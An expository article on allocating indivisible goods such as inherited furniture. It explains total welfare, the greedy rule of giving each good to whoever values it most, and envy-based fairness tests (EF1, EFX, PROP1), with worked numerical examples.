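# Greatest total welfare and fairness in the greedy allocation of indivisible goods

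## Goods, values, total welfare and envy

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who all want them, usually to different degrees. One branch concerns indivisible goods, objects that must each go whole to one person. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) gives everyday examples, including heirs dividing an estate, couples dividing a household when they separate, and sports teams drafting athletes.

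The mathematical study of fair division began with divisible goods. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, dates the first formal model to 1948, when Hugo Steinhaus described the sharing of a cake. Two people can share a cake without either preferring the other's piece if one cuts it into two parts that she values equally and the other chooses. This method does not work for indivisible goods such as a piano or a wedding ring.

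*The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver* describes how eight grandchildren shared out silver heirlooms when they found the idea of paying each other distasteful. Their procedure turned each grandchild's stated preferences into numbers, then calculated what chance of each object that grandchild would buy with a fixed budget of artificial money. The artificial market was unusual, but nearly all the theory starts from the same kind of numbers.

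### Agents, bundles and the total

An agent is a person or party who receives something, a good is an object that must go whole to one agent, and a bundle is the set of goods that one agent receives. An allocation gives every good to exactly one agent, and some bundles may be empty. Suppose a brother and sister, Ann and Ben, are clearing a parent's flat and have four goods to divide. Each of them puts a number on each good:

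| | a | b | c | d | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Ben | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 |

Good a might be a worn armchair that Ann rather likes and Ben hardly values, and the other three might be silver candlesticks. With two agents and four goods there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible allocations. With eight agents and twenty goods there are more than a billion billion.

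Values are additive if an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. Ann's value for a and b together is 10 + 30 = 40. In symbols, with $v_i(g)$ for agent $i$'s value for good $g$, her value for a bundle $S$ is

$$v_i(S)=\sum_{g\in S} v_i(g).$$

Additivity is convenient because an agent's values for the individual goods determine its value for every bundle. But values are not always additive. In *Indivisible Goods*, a set of lecture notes from a Harvard course, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) give the examples of a fifth apple, which adds less value than the first, and a single sock, which may be worth nothing without the other. Additivity is often a tolerable approximation for the contents of a flat, though less so for a table and its matching chairs.

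Values are normalised if every agent's values for all the goods sum to the same number, here 100. If Ben had written 2, 66, 66, 66, his row would sum to 200, and halving each entry would give the row in the table without changing his preferences. Rescaling matters when adding Ann's values to Ben's, because otherwise an heir who states values in cents would outweigh one who states them in dollars. Normalising is a choice, though, since it gives equal weight to someone who badly wants the whole estate and someone who hardly cares about any of it.

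Total welfare, which economists also call utilitarian welfare, is the sum over agents of each agent's value for her own bundle. If Ann receives a and b while Ben receives c and d, it is 40 + 66 = 106. In symbols, for an allocation that gives agent $i$ the bundle $A_i$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(A_i).$$

An optimal allocation has the greatest possible total welfare. When values are additive, the greedy rule always finds one by giving each good to the agent who values it most. Total welfare does not depend on how evenly the agents share it. If Ann receives b and c while Ben receives a and d, the total is 60 + 34 = 94. If Ben receives all four goods, the total is 100.

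Pareto optimality is a weaker notion of efficiency that doesn't require adding up values across people. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Acharya and de Raaij give an example with two players and two goods, g and h. The first player values both goods at 10, and the second values g at 100 and h at 0. If the first player holds g and the second holds h, their values are 10 and 0. Swapping the goods makes their values 10 and 100, so the original allocation was not Pareto optimal.

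Every optimal allocation is Pareto optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total. But not every Pareto optimal allocation is optimal. In the Ann and Ben example, all sixteen allocations are Pareto optimal, including the two that leave one of them with nothing. As Ann's value rises from 0 to 100 across the possible outcomes, Ben's falls at every step, so no change can help one without hurting the other.

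### Why nobody can promise an allocation without envy

Agent $i$ envies agent $j$ if she values $j$'s bundle above her own, that is, if $v_i(A_i) < v_i(A_j)$. When Ann holds a and b and Ben holds c and d, Ann values her own bundle at 40 and Ben's at 60, so she envies him. Ben values his own bundle at 66 and Ann's at 1 + 33 = 34, so he does not envy her. Each comparison uses only one agent's values, so doubling all of Ben's values would change the total welfare but not who envies whom.

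An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another's bundle more than her own. With additive values, envy-freeness also guarantees each of $n$ agents her proportional share, which is $1/n$ of her value for all the goods. This is because she values her own bundle at least as much as any other, so it is worth at least the average of the $n$ bundles to her.

Envy-freeness is a natural requirement, but it is impossible when there is only one good and two agents both want it, because one of them gets nothing. King Solomon's dispute over the baby, which Quanta Magazine retells, has this form. A coin toss gives both sides an equal chance beforehand, but one of them still ends up with nothing.

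An envy-free allocation may not exist even when there are more goods than agents. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), gives an example with five goods and three agents, here called Cara, Dan and Eve. Cara values the goods at 15, 3, 2, 2, 6, Dan at 7, 5, 5, 5, 7, and Eve at 20, 3, 3, 3, 3. Eve's proportional share is a third of 32, so she needs either the first good or all four of the others. If she takes the four, Cara or Dan receives nothing. If she takes the first good, Cara needs three of the remaining goods to reach a third of 28, and Dan needs two to reach a third of 29, but only four goods remain. No allocation is proportional, so none is envy-free.

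How often an envy-free allocation exists depends on the case. Aziz, Huang and colleagues (2020) found one in only 11.2% of the 900 artificial cases they generated for *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*. These were hard cases, with as many goods as agents, from two to seven of each. An agent with no goods would envy whoever held her favourite, so an envy-free allocation had to give each agent exactly one good, and that good had to be her favourite. The 11.2% is therefore the share of cases in which no two agents had the same favourite. An envy-free allocation should be much more likely for an estate with sixty objects and three heirs, though it isn't guaranteed.

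### Envy-free up to one good

The usual response is to tolerate envy that rests on a single good. An allocation is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if any envy disappears once at most one good is removed from the envied bundle. The removal is a thought experiment, and nobody hands anything back. Allowing $k$ removals instead of one gives EFk. Formally, an allocation is EFk if for every pair of agents $i$ and $j$ there is a set $S$ of at most $k$ goods in $A_j$ with

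$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ v_i(A_j\setminus S).$$

Amanatidis and colleagues trace the idea of EF1 to work by Richard Lipton and three co-authors in 2004 and credit its formal definition to the economist Eric Budish in 2011. Unlike envy-freeness, EF1 can always be achieved, for any number of agents and goods.

With additive values, testing for envy-freeness up to one good takes a few subtractions. For each agent, we take her value for each other agent's bundle, subtract her value for the good she values most in it, and compare the result with her value for her own bundle.

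In the earlier allocation, Ann has a and b and Ben has c and d. Ann values her own bundle at 40 and Ben's at 60. Without c, Ben's bundle is worth only 30 to her, so she would no longer envy him. Ben values his own bundle at 66 and Ann's at 34, so he doesn't envy her. The allocation is therefore EF1.

If Ann instead gets only b and Ben gets a, c and d, Ann values her own bundle at 30 and Ben's at 70. Removing c from Ben's bundle leaves 40, still more than 30, so the allocation is not EF1. Removing d as well leaves 10, and the allocation is EF2.

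A related test compares each agent with her proportional share and ignores how the other goods are spread among the other agents. An allocation is proportional up to one good, or PROP1, if adding at most one good to her bundle would bring each agent to $1/n$ of her value for everything. With $M$ for the set of all goods, each agent $i$ needs a set $S$ of at most one good from outside her bundle such that

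$$v_i(A_i\cup S)\ \ge\ \frac{v_i(M)}{n}.$$

The share is 50 for both Ann and Ben. The allocation that gives Ann only b is PROP1, because adding c would raise her value from 30 to 60 and Ben already has 67. It is not EF1, as the subtraction above shows, so PROP1 is the weaker condition even with two agents.

In the other direction the implication always holds for additive values: every EF1 allocation is PROP1. To see why, take any agent $i$ and let $w$ be her value for the best good outside her bundle. Under EF1, removing one good from any other bundle ends her envy of it, and that good is worth at most $w$ to her. So no other bundle is worth more to her than $v_i(A_i)+w$. Add up her values for all $n$ bundles, her own and the $n-1$ others:

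$$v_i(M)\ \le\ n\,v_i(A_i)+(n-1)\,w.$$

Dividing by $n$ shows that her proportional share is at most $v_i(A_i)+\frac{n-1}{n}w$, which is no more than $v_i(A_i)+w$. Adding that one best good therefore brings her to at least her share. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) credits the result to Conitzer, Freeman and Shah in 2017 and extends it to some values with diminishing returns. The implication is useful in practice because an allocation that fails PROP1 cannot be EF1, and checking PROP1 takes one comparison per agent, while checking EF1 takes one for every ordered pair of agents.

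### The stricter test, EFX

EF1 can be a weak requirement because the good it ignores may be the most valuable one, such as a house in an inheritance. An heir who receives a few pieces of furniture may still feel unfairly treated, even if she would not envy the other heir's share without the house. A stricter condition, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires that removing any single good from the envied bundle would end the envy, even the good that the envious agent values least.

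Hsu illustrates the difference between EF1 and EFX with two $1 coins and a $5 note. If Alice receives one coin and Bob the rest, the allocation is EF1, because Alice no longer envies Bob when she ignores the note. It is not EFX, because when she ignores Bob's coin instead, Bob still has $5 to her $1. Giving Alice both coins and Bob the note is EFX, because removing Bob's only good leaves nothing to envy, though Alice still has $3 less than Bob. In the Ann and Ben example, giving a and b to Ann and c and d to Ben is both EF1 and EFX, because Ann values c and d equally, so it makes no difference which one she ignores.

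An EFX allocation does not always exist when values are non-additive. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents and eight goods. When values are additive, an EFX allocation always exists for two or three agents, but the question is still open for four or more.

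## Giving each good to whoever values it most

With additive values, finding an optimal allocation takes no searching. The greedy rule has three steps:

1. Pick any good that nobody holds yet.
2. Give it to the agent who values it most. If several agents tie for the highest value, give it to any of them.
3. Repeat until no goods remain.

To see why this works, take any allocation and write $h(g)$ for the agent who holds good $g$. Since every good lies in exactly one bundle, we can add up total welfare good by good instead of agent by agent:

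$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(A_i)=\sum_{g\in M} v_{h(g)}(g).$$

The total now has one term per good, and the choice of who holds a good affects only that good's term. Each term is at most the highest value any agent puts on that good. The greedy rule reaches this maximum for every good, so no allocation has a larger total.

The order of the goods therefore makes no difference. The rule also takes little computation, because it uses each agent's value for each good once. With eight agents and twenty goods, there are only 160 values.

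The same sum tells us how far any other allocation falls short of the optimum:

$$\sum_{g\in M}\Big(\max_i v_i(g)-v_{h(g)}(g)\Big).$$

The shortfall is zero only if every good is with an agent who values it most. So the greedy rule can produce any optimal allocation, given the right way of breaking ties. As Bu and Tao (2026) note in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, to test whether a proposed allocation is optimal when values are additive, we only need to check that no agent values a good more than its holder does.

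Ties can make many allocations optimal. If two agents tie on each of ten goods, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to break the ties, all with the same total welfare. If two agents have identical values for everything, every allocation is optimal, including the one that gives everything to one of them.

There are no ties between Ann and Ben. Ann values a at 10 and Ben values it at 1, so Ann gets it. Ben values each of b, c and d at 33 and Ann values each at 30, so he gets all three. The total is 10 + 99 = 109. Moving a to Ben would lower the total by 9, and moving b, c or d to Ann would lower it by 3, which is why giving a and b to Ann and c and d to Ben came to 106. Ann envies Ben because she gets only 10 out of her 100, while he gets three goods that she values almost as much as he does.

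### When one good can replace another

The proof relies on additivity, since it assumes that a good's value to an agent doesn't depend on what else she holds. When it does depend on that, the natural version of the rule looks at marginal value, the amount a good adds to what the agent already has:

$$v_i(g\mid S)=v_i(S\cup\{g\})-v_i(S).$$

The rule still takes the goods one at a time, but now gives each to the agent with the highest marginal value for it. With additive values, this is the same rule as before.

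Suppose Cal needs only one desk, and values desk p, desk q, or both together at 10. Dee has room only for p, which she values at 9, and she values q at 0. If p comes up first, Cal gets it because he values it more than Dee does. Then q adds nothing for either of them, and the total is 10. If q comes up first, Cal gets it, after which p adds 0 for him and 9 for Dee. Dee therefore gets p, and the total is 19, the highest possible. So the order of the goods can change the total when values are not additive.

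Cal's values are submodular, meaning that a good never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (2002) that when every agent's values are submodular, the greedy rule reaches at least half of the greatest possible total, whatever the order of the goods.

Their proof follows the rule one good at a time. Suppose the first good, x, goes to agent $j$, who values it at $v$. The remaining problem leaves out x and counts $j$'s value for a bundle as only what the bundle adds to x. To bound how much smaller the best total can be in this problem, they start with an optimal allocation of the original problem and delete x from it.

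- The agent who held x in the optimal allocation loses at most $v$. Submodularity means that x added no more to her bundle than it was worth to her alone, and the rule gave x to $j$ because nobody valued it above $v$.
- Agent $j$ loses at most $v$, since that is the amount already counted for x.

So the best total still available drops by at most $2v$, while the greedy total rises by $v$. The remaining problem is also submodular, so the same argument applies to each later good. The final greedy total is therefore at least half of the optimum.

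In the desk example, the first step gains 10 and reduces the best remaining total from 19 to 0, a drop of 19, which is within the allowed 20. If Dee's value for p were 9.99, the rule would reach 10 out of a possible 19.99, so one half is the best possible guarantee for this rule in the worst order.

The greedy rule does slightly better when the goods come in random order. Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2017), in *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization*, showed that it then achieves at least 50.52% of the optimum on average. *Online Submodular Maximization* (2018) raised the figure to 50.96% with a simpler proof. The gains are small, but no one had previously proved any fixed improvement on one half for a random order. For a somewhat more general problem, the 2018 paper also showed that the greedy rule's guarantee cannot exceed 57.6%.

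Other methods can do better if all the goods are available from the start. Korula and colleagues note that beating one half was an open problem for nearly 40 years, until Jan Vondrák found an algorithm that guarantees $1-1/e$, or about 63%. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, according to Klimm and Knaack (2026) in *Submodular Welfare Maximization with Budget Constraints in the Random-Order Model*. If each good must go to someone before the next one appears, and the goods come in the worst possible order, no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction above the greedy rule's one half. Kapralov, Post and Vondrák (2012) proved this in *Online submodular welfare maximization*, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

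A small example shows why exact answers are hard to find here. Suppose Cal values four goods at 3, 5, 6 and 7, and his values are additive. Dee values each good at twice as much as Cal does, but never values a bundle at more than 22, perhaps because that is all she can spend. Until she reaches that limit, each good she receives raises the total by the amount Cal values it at. The greatest total is 32, which requires giving Dee goods that Cal values at exactly 11 together, and only the 5 and the 6 add up to that. The greedy rule, taking the goods in the order listed, gives Dee the 3 and the 5 and reaches a total of 29.

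Finding the best allocation therefore means choosing some of the numbers so that they add up to a target. This is a classic NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for long lists, although four numbers are easy. Lehmann and colleagues used this construction to prove that finding an optimal allocation is NP-hard even with two agents whose values are additive up to a limit.

The problem is easier when values satisfy the gross substitutes condition, which means that raising the price of one good never reduces an agent's demand for another. In that case an old procedure by the economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, which Lehmann and colleagues describe, gets as close to the optimum as we like. Every price starts at zero. In each round, each agent names the bundle she would like best at the current prices, and the price of any good that more than one agent wants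 goes up by a small step. The process stops when no two agents want the same good. In the desk example, suppose Cal and Dee both ask for p. Its price rises to 1, Cal switches to q, which is still free, and the total is 19. Nobody has to pay these prices.

### When goods belong together

The greedy rule does much worse when goods are worth more together than apart. Suppose Cal values a pair of antique candlesticks at 100 and a single one at nothing, while Dee values each at 1. The first candlestick adds 0 for Cal and 1 for Dee, so Dee gets it. Cal can no longer complete the pair, so Dee gets the second one too. The total is 2, but giving Cal both would make it 100. If Cal valued the pair at a million, the greedy total would still be 2, so the greedy rule can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest possible total.

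The rule goes wrong because it never considers two goods at once, but a cleverer method cannot fully avoid the problem either. *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (2014) explains that with unrestricted complements, the greatest total is as hard to approximate as the independent set problem, a notoriously difficult question about networks. Checking whether a proposed allocation is optimal is also hard. Bu and Tao show that this check is coNP-complete, even with two agents, for general values, where the only requirement is that more goods are never worse.

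The greedy rule still has a guarantee when the complements are mild. Lehmann and colleagues consider the case where a good's marginal value can rise as the bundle grows, but never to more than $a$ times what it was. The rule then reaches at least $1/(1+a)$ of the optimum. If Cal valued one candlestick at 20 and the pair at 100, the second would add 80, four times as much as the first, so $a$ would be 4 and the guarantee would be one fifth. If Dee valued each candlestick at 21, the rule would give her both and reach 42 out of a possible 100.

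*Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) gives another guarantee, $1/(d+2)$, where $d$ is roughly the number of other goods that can make a given good more valuable. For a pair of candlesticks, $d$ is 1 and the guarantee is one third. The rule that hands out goods one at a time cannot achieve this, since it reached only 2 out of 100 in the first example.

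An heir or executor can often avoid the problem by deciding in advance what counts as one good. If the candlesticks are allocated as a pair, Cal gets them, with a value of 100 against 2.

### Exaggerated reports

So far we have assumed that agents report their values honestly. Aziz and colleagues state the same assumption and leave manipulation for later work. But *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that under the greedy rule, an agent who reports the highest value for every good gets all of them. If Ann reported 1,000 for each of the four goods in the flat, she would get everything, and the true total would be 100 instead of 109.

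Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) show in *It's Not All Black and White* that when reports to the greedy rule have an upper limit, reporting the limit for every good never leaves an agent worse off than telling the truth, whatever the others report, and sometimes leaves her better off. If everyone does this, every good ends in a tie and the allocation no longer depends on what anyone wants.

Normalising the reports prevents this. Ann's four entries of 1,000 become 25 each, and she wins only a, as she would have with an honest report. She now has to lower one number to raise another, and she cannot outbid Ben on everything because their numbers have the same sum.

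If she knows that Ben will report 1, 33, 33, 33, she can still gain by moving points around and reporting 2, 34, 34, 30. She would win a, b and c, which are worth 70 to her, instead of the 10 she would get by telling the truth. Ben would get only d, and the total true value would fall from 109 to 103.

If she has guessed wrong about Ben, the same report can hurt her. Suppose Ben writes 5, 35, 35, 25. An honest report would win Ann a and d, worth 40 to her, but her false report wins only d, worth 30. Hartman and colleagues prove that with three or more goods and normalised reports, no false report is safe for an agent who knows nothing about the others. But knowing one other agent's report can make a false report safe. If a rival reports 0 for a good that Ann wants and slightly more than her true value for every other good, an honest report could win her only that good, so she loses nothing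 by putting all her points on it. The result therefore gives weak protection in a family, where people often know each other's tastes.

Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, use a different test. They call a false report an obvious manipulation if it improves the agent's best possible outcome or her worst possible one. With two agents, the normalised greedy rule always allows obvious manipulations. Suppose Ann values two goods at 2/3 and 1/3 and ties go to her. If she reports honestly, Ben may outbid her for the first good, leaving her with 1/3. If she reports 1 and 0, he can at most tie, so she gets at least 2/3. With three or more agents and a suitable way of breaking ties, there are no obvious manipulations. One rival can outbid her on one good while another outbids her on the rest, so whatever she reports, she could end up with nothing.

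Passing this test is not very reassuring. The greedy rule without normalising also passes, even though agents can exaggerate their values without penalty, because under that rule an agent's best case is always to get everything and her worst case is always to get nothing.

Psomas and Verma cite the known result that, without payments, any rule that always makes honesty the best policy and always gives a Pareto optimal allocation must be a dictatorship, in which one agent takes what she wants first. This holds however the rule is adjusted.

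When values are additive and the highest bidder for each good pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misreporting. With submodular values, payments may not be enough to make bidders report honestly under the greedy rule. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two goods, x and y, and two bidders, Red and Green. Red values x at 10, y at 6 and both at 11. Green's values for x, y and both are either 11, 10 and 18 or 9, 10 and 19, and only Green knows which.

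With the first set of values, the rule gives Green x by 11 to 10 and then y by 7 to 6, at some combined price $P$. With the second set, it gives Green only y, at some price $Q$. For Green to gain nothing by lying in the first case, $18-P$ must be at least $10-Q$, so $P$ can exceed $Q$ by at most 8. For the same to hold in the second case, $10-Q$ must be at least $19-P$, so $P$ must exceed $Q$ by at least 9. No pair of prices meets both conditions.

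## Testing the greedy allocation for envy

The greedy rule compares agents on one good at a time and takes no account of what each has already won. Whoever runs it therefore has to check the finished bundles for envy. The EF1 test has four steps for each ordered pair of agents $i$ and $j$:

1. Add up $i$'s values for the goods in her own bundle.
2. Add up $i$'s values for the goods in $j$'s bundle. If $j$ has no goods, the pair passes.
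3. Find the good in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values most, and subtract her value for it from the sum in step 2.
4. If the result is no more than $i$'s value for her own bundle, the pair passes.

The allocation is EF1 if every pair passes. To test EFk, subtract $i$'s $k$ highest values in step 3 instead of only the highest.

Aziz and colleagues point out that when two agents share the goods optimally, at most one of them envies the other. If both did, swapping their bundles would raise total welfare. The same argument covers longer cycles. If Ann envied Ben, Ben envied Cal and Cal envied Ann, giving each the bundle he or she envied would raise the total. So envy in an optimal allocation never forms a cycle, and at least one agent envies nobody. With eight agents, at most 28 of the 56 ordered pairs can involve envy.

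Some greedy allocations pass. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items: Envy-Freeness vs. Efficiency Revisited* (2026) has an example with two agents, here called Fay and Gil:

| | a | b | c | d | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Gil | 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 21 |

The greedy rule gives a and b to Fay and c and d to Gil, for a total welfare of 13 + 10 = 23. Gil values his own bundle at 10 and Fay's at 11, so he envies her. Without b, her bundle is worth only 4 to him, so the allocation is envy-free up to one good. Fay values Gil's bundle at 8 and does not envy him. No allocation of these goods is envy-free, because each agent values all four goods at 21 and would need at least two of a, b and c to reach half of that. No allocation leaves the worse-off agent with more than 10.

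### One agent values everything more

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, give an example where the greedy rule fails badly. One agent values each of ten goods at 1, and the other values each at a billion, so the greedy rule gives all ten to the second agent.

The first agent values her own bundle at 0 and the other bundle at 10, or 9 without one good, so the allocation is not EF1. She would still envy the other agent after nine goods were removed, because the remaining good is worth 1 to her. The allocation also fails PROP1, since her proportional share is 5 and one more good would raise her value only to 1.

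The failure doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If the second agent valued each good at 1.01, the greedy rule would still give her everything. An equal split would lower the total only from 10.10 to 10.05.

The cause is the units in which the agents state their values. Rescaling one agent's values does not change who envies whom in a given allocation, but it can change who values each good most, and so who gets it. The greedy allocation lacks what Eckart and colleagues call scale invariance, which requires that multiplying one agent's values by a positive number not change the allocation. Aziz and colleagues regard comparisons within one agent's values as more meaningful than comparisons between agents, so they use envy and proportional shares to judge fairness.

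Some rules that favour equality have the same weakness. Maximising the smaller of the two agents' values, for example, gives the first agent nine goods and the second agent one. The second agent values its own bundle at one billion and the other at nine billion, or eight billion with one good removed, so this allocation isn't EF1 either.

### Identical values

Normalising removes the difference in units. Both agents now value each of the ten goods at 10, so all 1,024 allocations are optimal, and who gets what depends only on the tie-breaking rule.

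If ties always go to the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet, she gets all ten goods and the other agent gets none. Tossing a coin for each good is better but still usually fails EF1. An agent with four goods values her own bundle at 40 and the other at 60, or 50 without one good, so only a five–five split is EF1. Of the 1,024 possible allocations, 252 are five–five splits, so the coin tosses produce one about a quarter of the time. Giving the goods to the two agents alternately would always produce one.

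These allocations have the same total welfare. Maximizing total welfare is one of the rules that Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, calls additive welfarist. Such a rule applies an increasing function to each agent's value for her own bundle and chooses the allocation with the largest sum of the results. For total welfare, the function leaves each value unchanged.

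Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, use two agents with identical values to show that such a rule can guarantee EF1 for two agents with normalised values only if its function is strictly concave. This means that an extra point counts for less the more an agent already has. Under the plain sum, one agent's sixth good counts as much as the other's fifth, so a six–four split of ten equally valued goods scores the same as a five–five split.

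This problem has come up in practice. Spliddit, a non-profit website for dividing things fairly, asks each user to spread 1,000 points over the goods. In January 2016 it received an email from one of four brothers who had to divide more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture. He had tried the site's demonstration with three people who each put 200 points on each of five goods. He asked why the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others.

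*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the result. The site's method at the time first looked for an envy-free allocation, then for a proportional one, and neither exists here. It then required each person to get at least her maximin share, which is the most she could guarantee herself if she divided the goods into three bundles and received the worst. Here that share is one good, worth 200. The site then looked for the greatest total among the allocations that met this requirement, but all of them had a total of 1,000.

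The three–one–one split fails the EF1 test. A person with one good values their own bundle at 200 and the largest bundle at 600, or 400 after one good is removed. A two–two–one split passes, because the person with one good values each larger bundle at 400, or 200 after one good is removed. Moving one good from the largest bundle to either of the others would have fixed the allocation without lowering the total.

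### Normalised values without ties

With two agents, normalising does stop one from outbidding the other on everything, so unless their values are identical, each of them wins something.

That something can be very little. In the Ann and Ben example, the greedy rule leaves Ann with only the armchair, a, while Ben gets the three candlesticks, which she values at 30 each. Ann's side of the test runs as follows:

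| Goods removed from Ben's bundle | Ann's value for what remains | Ann's value for her own bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |

The allocation fails EF1 and EF2, and it passes EF3 only because three removals leave Ben with nothing. It also fails PROP1, because adding one candlestick would bring Ann only to 40, below her proportional share of 50. Ben doesn't envy Ann, since he values her bundle at 1 and his own at 99.

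Ann loses all three candlesticks because she wants the armchair more than Ben does. She puts 10 of her 100 points on the armchair, which leaves 30 for each candlestick. Ben puts 1 point on the armchair, which leaves 33 for each candlestick. The greedy rule compares only their values for each good, so the two candlesticks Ben already has don't affect who gets the third.

With three agents, normalising no longer guarantees that everyone gets something. Suppose Hal, Ida and Jo are sharing four goods:

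| | p | q | r | s | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Ida | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Jo | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

Hal gets p and q, Jo gets r and s, and Ida gets nothing. Ida values all four goods equally, so each one goes to someone who values it more. She values each of the other bundles at 50, and still at 25 after one good is removed, so the allocation isn't EF1. It isn't PROP1 either, because adding one good would give her only 25, less than her proportional share of 33⅓.

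### Why no fixed number of removals is enough

The Ann and Ben allocation passes EF3, but there is no $k$ for which the greedy rule always satisfies EFk. We can show this by replacing the three candlesticks with $N$ smaller goods, such as pieces of cutlery. Ann values a at 10 and each of the others at $90/N$. Ben values a at 1 and each of the others at $99/N$. Both rows still sum to 100.

For every $N$, the greedy rule gives Ann only a and gives Ben the rest, for a total of 109. After $k$ removals from Ben's bundle, Ann values what remains at

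$$90-\frac{90k}{N}.$$

This is more than her 10 whenever $k<8N/9$. For any $k$, choosing $N=2k$ gives $8N/9=16k/9>k$, so the allocation fails EFk. The greedy rule therefore doesn't guarantee EFk for any fixed $k$, even with two agents and normalised values.

PROPk, which allows $k$ added goods instead of one, fails in the same way. Adding $k$ pieces of cutlery raises Ann's value to $10+90k/N$, which is below 50 whenever $k<4N/9$, for example when $N=3k$.

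| $N$ | Ann's value for each piece | Ben's value for each piece | Smallest $k$ that passes EFk | Smallest $k$ that passes PROPk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.1 | 80 | 40 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 800 | 400 |

Ben's total lead on the cutlery is 9 points in every row. With 900 pieces, he leads by only a hundredth of a point on each, but he still gets them all.

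Ann can do even worse. Suppose she values a at only 1, Ben values it at 0, and both give the rest of their points to the cutlery. Ann then gets 1 out of her 100, and she still envies Ben if fewer than $98N/99$ pieces are removed from his bundle. So normalising does not guarantee an agent any fixed positive share.

Eckart and colleagues reach a similar result by a more general method that starts with divisible goods. Suppose one agent values two such goods at 80 and 20, and another values them at 60 and 40. Total welfare is greatest when the first agent gets the first good and the second agent gets the second. The second agent then has 40, 10 less than her proportional share.

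If each good is cut into $z$ equal, indivisible pieces, the allocation with the greatest total welfare still gives each agent the same things, and the second agent is still 10 short of her proportional share. But each piece of the first good is worth only $60/z$ to her, so $k$ pieces are worth less than 10 when $z$ is greater than $6k$. Adding $k$ pieces is then not enough to make up her shortfall, so PROPk fails.

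The same step works for any rule that maximises a function of the agents' values. If the rule can leave someone short of her proportional share when the goods are divisible, cutting the goods finely enough makes PROPk fail for any chosen $k$. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) proved in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the agents' values, only maximising Nash welfare guarantees EFk for any fixed $k$.

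### Badly broken ties and real conflicts

A greedy allocation may fail the EF1 test because of how ties were broken, or because no optimal allocation passes. Checking only Ann's envy doesn't show which is the case. Suppose Ben's values are 1, 30, 30, 39 instead of 1, 33, 33, 33. Ann still wins a and Ben still wins d, but they tie on b and c. If both ties go to Ben, the bundles are the same as before, the total is again 109, and Ann again values her own bundle at 10 and Ben's at 90.

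This time we can make the allocation EF1 without lowering the total. If Ann gets either b or c, she values her own bundle at 40 and Ben's at 60, or 30 without one of his goods. The allocation is also EF1 if she gets both, because Ben values his own bundle at 39 and hers at 61, or 31 without one candlestick. So three of the four optimal allocations are EF1. With Ben's original values there are no ties, so the greedy allocation is the only optimal one.

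To find out which situation we are in, we can break the ties as favourably as possible for the agent who failed:

1. Give her every good on which she ties for the highest value.
2. Leave the agent she envies only the goods that he alone values most.
3. Run the EF1 test again for that pair.

If she still fails, no optimal allocation is EF1, because no other way of breaking the ties could leave her with more or him with less. This holds for any number of agents. With two agents, if each would pass after receiving all the tied goods, then some optimal allocation is EF1, and Aziz and colleagues give a quick procedure for finding one. With three or more agents, two of them may need the same tied good, so an optimal EF1 allocation may not exist even if every pair passes the check. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with three agents.

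Normalising can change whether any optimal allocation is EF1, as it does for the ten goods that one agent values at 1 each and the other at a billion each. Before normalising there are no ties, and no optimal allocation is EF1. After normalising every good is tied, and any five–five split is both optimal and EF1.

Very small changes can also turn one situation into the other. If Ben moved one point from d to each of b and c, his values would be 1, 31, 31, 37. He would win b, c and d outright, and no optimal allocation would be EF1. People who spread 100 points over the contents of a flat are rarely that precise, so an executor might reasonably treat a one-point lead as a tie.

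### How little an agent can have and still pass

An allocation can pass the EF1 test even if an agent gets nothing. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024) notes that any allocation giving each agent at most one good is EF1, since removing that good leaves nothing to envy. The greedy rule can produce such an allocation. Suppose Hal, Ida and Jo are sharing only two paintings, which Hal values at 60 and 40, Ida at 50 and 50, and Jo at 40 and 60. The rule gives Hal the first painting and Jo the second. Ida gets nothing, but the allocation is still EF1.

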